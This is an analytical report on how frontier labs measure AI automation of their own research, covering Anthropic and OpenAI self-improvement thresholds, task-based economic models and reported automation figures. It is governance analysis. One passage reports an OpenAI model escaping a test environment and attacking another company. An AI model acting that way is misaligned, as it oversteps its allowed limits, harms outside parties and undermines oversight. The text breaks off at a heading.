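"Twice as fast" depends on which period counts as normal. Anthropic's 2025 policy used 2018 to early 2024, and OpenAI uses 2024. Anthropic's current policy gives no dates and defines the baseline as the fastest sustained progress without "significant" AI contributions. If Anthropic counted a period when Claude was already speeding up its staff, the baseline would include some of the acceleration the company was trying to detect. Raising the baseline from 10 units of progress a year to 14, for example, would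 raise the threshold from 20 to 28.

The policies also measure different things. Anthropic's earlier threshold tracked the effective compute of the world's best model, so another company's progress could have triggered it. The current one refers to "aggregate capabilities" without specifying a scale. OpenAI counts model generations, which a company has some freedom to define. The required speedup varies too. Assuming the same baseline, a lab moving at three times its old pace would meet Anthropic's twofold threshold but not OpenAI's fivefold one.

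### Attribution and standards of proof

Even if a lab's pace clearly doubled, it would be hard to know why, since the lab has probably added staff and chips as well. Separating AI's share means estimating how fast the lab would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's April wording relied entirely on such an estimate. The July wording adds a pace that someone can look up but still requires the estimate.

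Anthropic deals with some of this uncertainty by asking only whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. This low standard is sensible because proof might arrive only after the acceleration had run for a year. The policy does not define "plausible" or "substantially", so one reader might accept a 20% chance that AI caused half the change, while another might want better than even odds.

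The July revision also made a different part of the test stricter. The trend now has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could". A company that expected the gains to level off could therefore accept that AI had doubled its pace and still conclude that it had not met the threshold.

A larger change is in how Anthropic treats uncertain cases. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Now the threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that it is, so an unresolved case can count as not crossed. OpenAI took the more cautious approach for cybersecurity when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, although it was not yet sure that Astra had them.

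### Companies judging themselves

These ambiguities matter more because the company settles them itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on its risk assessments. The policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the R&D threshold and has significant redactions. But Anthropic decides whether the model is past the threshold, so wrongly deciding that it is not could also remove the requirement for a review. As a partial safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time.

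OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject recommendations from an internal advisory group, and a board committee oversees the process. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that in the documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators, while biology and cybersecurity each had several. The critique also points out that OpenAI never explains what would count as a "superhuman" research scientist, even though AI already outperforms people at many narrow tasks.

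Outsiders have already disagreed with a company's reading of its own policy. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported on such a dispute in July, after an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain that threshold much better. The article also included the view that Critical might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Experts who disagree about a specific break-in are unlikely to agree about the pace of research, which is more diffuse.

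Outside review can catch errors when it happens. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated R&D. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

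### An outside proposal from 2025

An early alternative came from a two-day workshop of 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government. In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues turned the workshop's conclusions into two thresholds.

AI reaches the first threshold when a lab would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This is like Cotra's parity, except that only half the people leave, so AI would probably reach it sooner. Clymer and colleagues argue that by then developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect AI agents that misuse computing power. The proposed indicators are the amount of code that agents write, whether they can complete tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. A lab can track these, but no particular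 combination shows that losing the agents would reduce productivity more than losing half the staff.

The second threshold is defined by what the acceleration could lead to. AI agents would meet it if they could improve enough within about a year to be able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to improve this much with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. Before agents reach this threshold, developers should be ready to tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks, and to protect their software from both thieves and the AI itself. This definition needs no baseline period, but someone has to predict what the agents could become.

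Clymer and colleagues meant their thresholds to aid communication, not to trigger action, because most of the safety practices would take over two years to prepare. If a lab started preparing only after confirming that the pace of AI progress had doubled, its models would improve as much during the preparation as they previously did in four years.

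## How automating tasks adds up to replacing a job

A lab whose AI does 90% of its research tasks may still be far from able to replace its researchers, so the share of tasks AI can do may be a poor measure of progress toward full substitution. Much depends on how the tasks fit together, which economists have studied for decades with task-based models. In these models, output comes from many tasks, machines take over some of them, and people move to the rest.

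### Research as a set of tasks

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) models inventions that save labor but require more machinery. Producers adopt them only in countries with high productivity, because a machine is worth buying only if it costs less than the workers it replaces. Researchers at frontier labs are expensive, so a lab has good reason to hand tasks to AI even when the AI costs a lot to run.

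Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) models an economy in which the list of tasks can change. Inventors can either automate existing tasks or create new ones for people. If machines are cheap enough relative to wages, they eventually take over every task. Otherwise, the economy can settle into a balance where new tasks appear about as fast as machines take over old ones.

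Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this approach to AI and to the production of ideas. They combined it with the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-growing productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow-growing productivity take up more of it. Growth may then depend less on what people and machines do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. In a lab where AI means code takes almost no effort to produce, researchers would spend most of their time on whatever AI still can't do.

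### The elasticity of substitution

How much those remaining tasks hold a lab back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a lab that minimizes its costs will do about σ% more of the first relative to the second.

At σ = 0 the lab needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame. Extra wheels are useless without frames. At σ = 1, doubling one task makes up for halving another that is equally important. Above 1, the lab could skip a task entirely and still produce something.

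The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula assumes that σ is the same for every pair of tasks. With n equally important tasks, it is:

Y = [(X₁^ρ + X₂^ρ + … + Xₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the lab's effective research labor, and each X is the amount of one task that gets done. The formula is a kind of average that gives extra weight to the scarcest tasks when σ is low. At σ = 0.5 it becomes the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/X. For example, a lab that does 1 unit of one task and 10 units of another gets 2 ÷ (1/1 + 1/10), or about 1.8. Even an unlimited amount of the second task would only raise this to 2. As σ approaches 0, Y approaches the smallest X, which is 1 in this example, so doing more of the second task no longer raises Y.

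### A lab with ten researchers and ten tasks

Suppose a lab has ten researchers and ten equally important tasks. Each researcher does one unit of one task, so Y is 1. AI then takes over nine of the tasks and can do an unlimited amount of each.

At σ = 0.5, 1/X falls to zero for the nine automated tasks, leaving only the tenth task in the sum. Y rises to 10 even if nobody changes jobs. If the nine displaced researchers all join the tenth task, the lab does ten times as much of it and Y reaches 100. At σ = 0, Y stays at 1 if nobody moves, because the lab does no more of the tenth task than before, and rises to 10 if all nine do.

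More generally, if AI automates a share f of the tasks and people spread themselves over the remainder, then for any σ below 1:

labor uplift = (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the same expression for the case where people are equally good at every task.

| Share automated (f) | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
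| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

The σ = 0 column is the limit set by Amdahl's law. If a share f of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/s). When s is unlimited, this simplifies to 1/(1 − f). For example, if one hour of a ten-hour program can't be sped up, the program will always take at least an hour.

These figures assume that every task has equal weight and that people can do any remaining task equally well. They also make the strong assumption that the supply of AI labor is unlimited. At σ = 0, AI has to do ten times as much work on the nine automated tasks as people did, or those tasks will limit the lab's output instead. The formula covers research labor but not experiment compute.

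### What "90% automated" leaves open

If AI does 90% of a lab's research tasks, the uplift could therefore be 10, 27 or 100. There could also be no uplift, if σ is 0 and nobody moves to the remaining tasks. Small errors in the share matter more as the share rises. If the true share is 95% rather than the reported 90%, the uplift doubles at σ = 0 and quadruples at σ = 0.5.

Counting tasks is unreliable because the count depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If AI does five tasks out of ten, its share is 50%. Splitting each of those five into three raises the share to 15 out of 20, or 75%, although the work hasn't changed. Working time is a better basis. When tasks differ in size, the formula still holds if f is the share of researchers' time that the automated tasks took before AI arrived. Later timesheets can't be used to measure f, because researchers will have moved to the remaining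 tasks.

Measuring time also shows whether AI handles only the easy cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which studies the automation of governance reviews, points out that success on routine cases doesn't reveal whether the remaining ones take more work than average. If AI handles 90% of failed training runs, but the other 10% took up 40% of the time, then the uplift on that work at σ = 0 is only 2.5.

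How freely people can move between tasks matters as much as σ. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes people can move instantly to any task that machines can't yet do, and notes that slower movement would make those tasks a worse bottleneck. A lab may have hundreds of excellent engineers but only a few people with the judgement to choose its main experiments. If only three of the ten researchers in the example can do the tenth task, the uplift is 3 at σ = 0 and 30 at σ = 0.5, both less than a third of what they would be if all ten could.

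The gap between uplift and full substitution is even larger. For any σ below 1, output falls to zero if any one task is left undone. A lab could automate 99% of its work and raise its effective labor 10,000-fold but still produce nothing without people, in which case it would not have reached even what Cotra calls adequacy.

More realistically, AI could do some of the last task. Suppose the lab's ten researchers do 10 units of it and AI does another 10, with everything else unlimited. Removing the researchers would halve the lab's effective labor. To keep the loss below 25%, AI would have to do more than 30 units, three times what the whole staff does when working on nothing else. (If experiment compute also limits the pace, the lab's pace would fall by less than its labor.) Whether substitution is full therefore depends on the last tasks, and an average over all tasks gives very little information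 about them.

### The weak-link argument

Some economists expect tasks that are hard to automate to slow the effects of AI for decades. They call these tasks weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Charles Jones of Stanford, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that people now have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) explains that computers can invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

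To quantify the argument, Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on research into how easily machines and workers can replace each other across the economy. The average estimate in one review of that research is 0.3, and other recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as an upper limit for σ between tasks, because they also reflect machines taking over new tasks. They also note that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since the dot-com era, despite an enormous increase in computing power. This is what one would expect if other tasks were limiting the gains from computers.

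With σ at 0.3, unlimited AI output on tasks that make up a third of the US economy would raise total output by only about 18%. That calculation leaves everyone else's work unchanged and doesn't move displaced workers to other tasks. The full model lets workers move, and in it automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. Even so, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines throughout the economy improved as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040 and explode before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed people.

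Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give to such bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor praises much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. Both sides could accept the CES formula and still disagree about when the last tasks will be automated.

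These forecasts are of little use for predicting what happens inside a frontier lab. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include comforting a patient with dementia, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class, none of which a lab needs in order to improve a model. Their model also uses a single automation process for goods and ideas, so it can't represent a world where AI automates AI research years before it automates plumbing. We can't assume that σ = 0.3, which comes from national statistics, holds for research. For example, careful analysis can sometimes make up for running fewer experiments, which would make σ higher. The argument still applies inside the lab, though, if choosing research directions is essential and AI is bad at it.

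### When the quality of each task matters

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so enough poor work can equal a smaller amount of good work. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) instead multiplies the qualities of a job's tasks together, so one badly done task can spoil the whole product. The title refers to the O-ring, a small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

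Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model step by step. A worker divides a fixed number of hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time it gets. A firm then automates k of them at a fixed quality θ. The worker can now concentrate on the other n − k tasks, and does each of them better. If each task originally had a quality of 1, output changes from 1 to:

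θ^k × (n / (n − k))^(n − k)

With nine of ten tasks automated, this is 10 × θ^9. If AI matches the worker's original quality, output rises tenfold, the same as under Amdahl's law. If its work is 20% worse on each task, output rises by only about a third, and if it is 30% worse, output falls by 60%. AI that is 20% better raises output more than 50-fold. A lab that automates 90% of its tasks could therefore become much more productive or less productive than before, depending on fairly small differences in quality.

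Common measures of a job's exposure to AI add up its tasks one by one. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that these measures overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on each other in this way. They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even if AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the value of automating the others. The share of a lab's tasks that are automated could therefore stay flat for a while and then rise suddenly, which would make it hard to extrapolate.

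It is less clear how fast the final tasks would be automated. The incentive to automate them is strong. At σ = 0, cutting the number of human tasks from ten to nine raises output by 11%, while cutting it from two to one doubles output. Imas adds that automating a job's only remaining task saves the worker's whole salary. But the remaining tasks may also be the hardest. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines improve by learning from data, and each halving of the share of tasks done by people takes longer than the one before, even when that share eventually reaches zero.

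### Ways around a weak link

A lab may not have to automate a task that is hard to automate if its research can proceed without that task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposes a detailed list of AI research tasks, gives the example of writing a memo to summarize key findings. AI systems might not need memos if they have other ways of sharing results. They might also make progress in ways so different from today's research that a list based on human work would not include them.

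This reply works well for tasks that exist mainly because people do the research, such as onboarding new staff or preparing slides for a meeting. It is weaker for choosing what to test, because a lab can change how it makes that choice but still has to decide which experiments use its chips. Jones and Tonetti treat redesign similarly. They count tilling soil by hand, with an ox and with a satellite-guided tractor as successively better ways to do one task, which remains even when machines can do it.

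A lab can also make up for low-quality ideas by testing more of them. Suppose only one in a hundred of an AI system's research ideas is good. If testing is nearly free, the lab can try 300 ideas and have a 95% chance of finding at least one good one. This is plausible for speeding up a piece of code, where a computer can check each attempt. But if each idea needs a $100,000 experiment, 300 attempts cost $30 million. The lab would then be replacing research judgement with experiment compute, and it may not have enough compute to do so. Testing more ideas also doesn't help if flaws in the work go unnoticed, since they would carry through to the final result, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model.

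Automated work may also need less coordination. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can run several neighboring steps as a chain. If a person does a step in the middle, someone has to hand the work over and the person has to understand what the AI has done so far. If the step takes an hour and the handovers take two, automating it saves three hours. So it can make sense to automate a step that a person does better, as long as the loss of quality is small. The time spent on handovers strengthens the case that the last human tasks matter more than their share of the work suggests, but it also gives labs another reason to automate them.

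### What the models leave out

The worked example assumes a fixed list of tasks, but AI also creates work for people. Someone may have to assign projects to agents, read their logs or investigate odd behavior. Suppose a lab has 100 tasks of equal length and AI takes over 90 of them, so people can divide their time among the other ten. If 20 new human tasks of the same length then appear, people have to cover 30, and at σ = 0 the uplift falls from 10 to 3.3. Jones and Tonetti likewise note that when every task is essential, adding new ones can easily reduce output. This is the "expanding pie" from the CSET workshop, applied to a single lab. But new tasks delay full substitution only if AI can't learn to do them too.

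Checking AI's work also reduces the uplift. The example assumes that an automated task takes no human time. If people instead need a tenth of the original time to check each task, Amdahl's law applies with s = 10. The uplift is then 5.3 instead of 10 with 90% of tasks automated, and 9.2 instead of 100 with 99%. Even with every task automated, it can't exceed 10 unless people check less or AI takes over the checking. A lab that skips the checks would look more automated and might move faster for a while, but nobody would know how much of its research was sound.

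Finally, real tasks are hard to separate. Researchers who write their own code notice strange results while debugging, and some of their best ideas may start there. If AI takes over the coding, they have more time to think about what to test next but may understand their experiments less well. Gans and Goldfarb's model includes the extra time but not what people no longer learn from doing the automated work. AI that does the coding and debugging might also pick up some of the judgement that the task list assigns to people. A simple tally of automated tasks can't capture how automating one task changes how well people or AI can do another.

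## How much of the research work AI does today

Frontier labs have begun to publish such tallies anyway. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. OpenAI has published figures on what its researchers use AI agents for and how often the agents succeed. Both companies borrowed from a scheme Epoch AI proposed in June 2026.

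### A task list for AI research

Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs and the tasks in each. Its nearest match to a frontier lab's researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has just 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

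Epoch AI therefore wrote a more detailed list of over 60 tasks for AI research alone, based on earlier literature and brainstorming. It split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. The list is also more detailed for work that requires research judgement, because people disagree about how soon AI will have that judgement.

The tasks belong to six phases. The *LeRoPE* project, which tested whether a language model should learn its own position frequencies, would go through all of them:

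| Phase | What it covers | Work on *LeRoPE* |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to start, continue and fund | Judging whether position encoding is worth the chips |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Choosing the comparison method and the model sizes |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing code that makes the frequencies learnable |
| Run | Training, testing, hardware and serving | Training the ladder of models and rescuing failed runs |
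| Analyze | Experiments, models and outside work | Comparing the two curves and checking for an overstated gain |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions | Writing the paper |

Each phase includes several kinds of work. "Run", for example, includes monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models reliable for users. These activities are harder to separate in practice. A researcher who sees a strange curve halfway through a run and stops it has monitored, analyzed and decided within a few minutes, and whoever classifies the work has to split those minutes between labels or pick one.

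Pistillo and colleagues point out that the list also leaves out safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents, though it covers which experiment to run next and whether to commit a lot of compute to a project.

### The six automation levels

Epoch AI rates each task by automation level, from AL0 to AL5. The examples below all concern the same task, finding out why the loss suddenly jumped during a training run.

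| Level | AI's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | A researcher reads the logs alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | The researcher asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | AI writes a plotting script, and the researcher checks it and does the rest |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI analyzes the logs and tests several explanations, but the researcher picks each explanation to test and puts the findings together |
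| AL4 | Leads | The researcher asks for the cause and a fix, corrects the agent once, and approves the result |
| AL5 | Autonomous | An agent notices the jump, fixes the cause and restarts the run with little or no human involvement |

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most for current figures. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work while a person directs it closely. At AL4, a person sets the goal and AI does most of the task from start to finish, but the person supervises and approves the work.

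### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic applied Epoch AI's automation levels to its own list of tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

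In August 2026, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with 26% at AL4 and none at AL5. So at least 64% was at AL3, where people still direct AI closely. The absence of work at AL5 is consistent with outside evidence. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found in November that AI still could not make major advances in the core of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

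The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. If much of the work was already close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of it across at once. The percentage could later plateau for the same reason, if the remaining tasks are further from the boundary.

The 26% figure doesn't support Pistillo and colleagues' conclusion that Anthropic is increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including safety assessments. At AL4, a person still has to give approval. An overall share also doesn't show whether the tasks Claude leads include safety assessments, since Claude could reach 26% by leading only coding and debugging.

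### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI sorted the tokens its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's categories. This breakdown excludes work people did without the agents. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were producing more tokens in every category, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

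The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* had expected roughly this order. They thought engineering tasks would be easier to automate than generating ideas, and predicted that automation would focus on coding first.

The small share of tokens spent on planning is weak evidence that people still do the planning. Choosing between two experiments may take a paragraph, while the code for the chosen one may take thousands of lines, so planning could remain a tiny share of tokens even if agents did all of it. OpenAI states directly that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is better evidence.

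The growth in technical help from AI seems to have changed how OpenAI's staff work. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead.

### How often the agents succeed

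OpenAI followed up in November with estimates of how often agents finish a task without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures, grouped by how long a person would need:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also differ greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the other 75% of these coding tasks as failures, but some may have succeeded after a person stepped in. Such help is probably common, since OpenAI found in September that people had intervened in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents finish 35 out of 100 tasks alone and another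 40 with help, their success rate is either 35% or 75%, depending on whether tasks finished with help count as successes.

An intervention could be anything from a one-line reminder to a complete change of approach, so counting interventions doesn't measure how much the agents depended on people. Someone who spends ten minutes advising an agent on an eight-hour task saves nearly a whole workday, but without that advice the agent might have produced nothing useful.

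These tasks may also be unrepresentative of research as a whole. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. This probably favors work with a clear result, such as code that passes its tests, over work like deciding whether an experiment was worth running. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and presumably avoid giving agents work they expect the agents to do badly. But they may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement.

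Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI reports success rates by type of task but not automation levels. Comparing OpenAI's 46% with Anthropic's 26% therefore can't show which company is further along.

### How the weights change the answer

AI's overall share of the work depends on how much each task counts. Suppose a small project has one task in each of Epoch AI's six phases, and AI leads "Build" and "Run". The figures below are invented. Hours are what people would have needed without AI, and importance is the lab's estimate of how much of the project's value depends on each phase.

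| Phase | Level | Hours | Agent tokens | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | AL2 | 10 | 1% | 50% |
| Design | AL3 | 20 | 4% | 20% |
| Build | AL4 | 40 | 60% | 10% |
| Run | AL4 | 10 | 25% | 5% |
| Analyze | AL3 | 15 | 8% | 10% |
| Communicate | AL3 | 5 | 2% | 5% |
| **Share AI leads** | | **50%** | **85%** | **15%** |

By a simple count of tasks, the share is 33%. A lab could truthfully report any of these four numbers. Weighting tasks by the hours they would take without AI is the best basis for estimating labor uplift, though bottlenecks can keep the uplift low even when the share is high. Weighting by importance better shows how much the lab still needs its people, but it is the most subjective method. Anthropic's published figures don't establish that 26% is a share of researchers' time, so putting it straight into an uplift formula would be a mistake.

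The choice of weights will matter more if reporting becomes compulsory. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report figures like Anthropic's. Unless companies have to use the same weights, each could choose weights that make it look more or less advanced.

### When the work itself changes

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a researcher does ten tasks a week and AI leads one of them, a routine analysis. Because the analysis now takes so little effort, she starts asking for ten a week instead of one. AI then leads 10 of her 19 tasks, so its share has risen from 10% to 53% even though its abilities haven't changed. The extra analyses may be useful, but they don't make her any easier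 to replace.

Measuring current working hours creates the opposite problem, because people record almost no time on tasks that agents have taken over. A task list drawn from July 2026 records includes work that labs do only because AI reduced the effort required, and it can miss work that people have already stopped doing.

Using a fixed list of research tasks from before AI was useful would solve part of this problem, but the list would become less relevant every year. A lab could report AI's share of both the tasks on the list and its current work. If only the share of current work rose, the likely explanation would be a change in the mix of work.

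### When AI does the grading

Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's own contribution, which makes it practical to assess thousands of tasks, but errors near the boundary between AL3 and AL4 could change the result a lot. The grades put the share of work that Claude leads at 26%. If a tenth of the work graded AL3 belonged at AL4, that share would be at least 32%. If a quarter of the work graded AL4 belonged at AL3, it would be just under 20%. A consistent bias would affect the estimated share more than its change between the two months, provided that the same judge graded both months in the same way.

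Records may also misrepresent who did the thinking. A researcher might work out an idea over lunch and then give an agent a two-line instruction. In the log, the agent would appear to have done nearly everything.

Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, writes that outside verification would need a common method and a check on the judge by third parties or another company's model. Another company's model would help with any tendency of Claude to favor itself, but it would read the same incomplete records. The people who did the work could fill in some of what is missing. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and studied usage data. A similar study could compare the judge's grades with those that staff give a random sample of their own tasks.

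### The levels that full substitution would require

A lab where AI leads 100% of the work might still fail the removal test. AL4 begins with a person's request and ends with a person's approval. Without people, AI would have to decide what to request, notice its own mistakes and judge when the work was finished. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If replies were instant, sessions might finish in as little as a fifth of the time. But the figure doesn't show how often Claude could have continued correctly without a reply.

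Full substitution therefore requires AI to be able to do every essential task at AL5, well and fast enough for the lab to keep more than 75% of its pace. Tasks that exist only because people work there could stay at AL0. A lab with 80% of its tasks at AL5 could pass if the other 20% were all of this kind, but a lab with 99% could fail if the remaining 1% included an essential task. Judging full substitution thus requires knowing which tasks are at the lowest levels, as well as how many tasks are at each level.

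High success rates on single tasks may not be enough either, because research joins many tasks together. Suppose a project takes ten tasks in a row, and one failure ruins it. If agents succeed at each task 79% of the time, OpenAI's rate for monitoring runs, they would finish only about 9% of projects. To finish 75%, they would need a success rate of just over 97% per task. If agents could always tell when they had failed and could retry each failed task once, they would finish about 64% of projects with the same 79% rate. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is optimistic for retries, since an agent that misunderstands a problem may well misunderstand it again. Even so, the difference between 9% and 64% shows why catching errors, which people now do at AL4, is so important.

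The current levels could also understate what AI can do, because they reflect how a lab works, and a cautious lab may insist on approving work its agents would have got right. Some lines of research may also be much closer to AL5 than the average. In one Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues describe, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

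A lab could find out how much its approvals matter by having agents finish a random sample of AL4 tasks with no human input after the first request. Staff who didn't know which tasks were in the sample could compare the results with normal work. If the unsupervised results were just as good, much of the work at AL4 would already be ready for AL5. A person would still make each request, so the lab would need a separate test of whether AI can choose what to work on.

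## Whether more research labor helps when computing power is fixed

Even if AI agents could do all of a lab's research without human help, they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. A lab with ten times as much research labor and the same number of chips could write far more code and think through more ideas, but it couldn't test ten times as many ideas with experiments of the same size. How much faster it would progress depends on how well extra labor can make up for limited computing power for experiments.

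### Labor and compute as inputs

A production function is a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. Here the output is research effort, which drives the improvement of a lab's methods, and the inputs are research labor (L) and experiment compute (K). Economists often combine them with the CES formula, this time with a weight on each input:

research effort = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

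K, L and research effort all equal 1 today. The weight a reflects how much compute matters at today's levels. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a weight equals the input's share of research spending if the lab minimizes its costs.

In this formula, σ measures how easily labor can replace experiment compute. It is easy to confuse with the elasticity between research tasks, such as coding and choosing experiments, or with the elasticity between a human and an AI worker on the same task. The three can differ widely within one lab. For example, AI might replace a researcher perfectly on every task and still be a poor replacement for experiment compute.

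The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats substitution between people and AI separately from substitution between tasks. People and AI are perfect substitutes on any task AI can do, while the elasticity between tasks is 0.61, the value in GATE. Uncertainty about this elasticity, which could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.83, accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress would keep accelerating by itself. But this doesn't show that compute bottlenecks are unimportant, because the model counts only the chips that run AI workers as compute and leaves out the compute used for experiments. The paper also supports its range for the elasticity between tasks partly with estimates of substitution between labor and research compute, which is a different quantity.

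### The ceiling on research speed

Suppose labor and compute have equal weights, and a lab adds labor without adding any experiment compute. If its pace is proportional to its research effort, it speeds up by these factors:

| σ | 10 times the labor | 900 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No ceiling |

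At σ = 0.5, research effort is the harmonic mean of labor and compute, so no number of AI researchers could more than double the pace. At σ = 1, it is the square root of their product, so every tenfold increase in labor multiplies the pace by about 3.2. The rule of thumb Kwa uses to convert labor uplift into an R&D speedup also assumes σ = 1, with slightly more weight on labor.

With ten times the labor, the choice of σ makes less than a twofold difference. It matters much more once AI labor is hundreds of times as plentiful as the human labor it replaced.

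The ceiling also depends on the weights given to compute and labor. For any σ below 1, it is (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ)), where a is compute's weight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labor's share of R&D spending in the wider economy at about 70%. That would leave compute a weight of 30% and raise the ceiling at σ = 0.5 to 3.3, from 2 with equal weights. But frontier labs spend unusually heavily on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceiling is 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and 2.8 at σ = 0.71.

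Running the AI researchers can lower the ceiling further if it takes chips away from experiments. If it takes a fifth of them, the equal-weights ceiling at σ = 0.5 drops from 2 to 1.6.

### Full substitution without much acceleration

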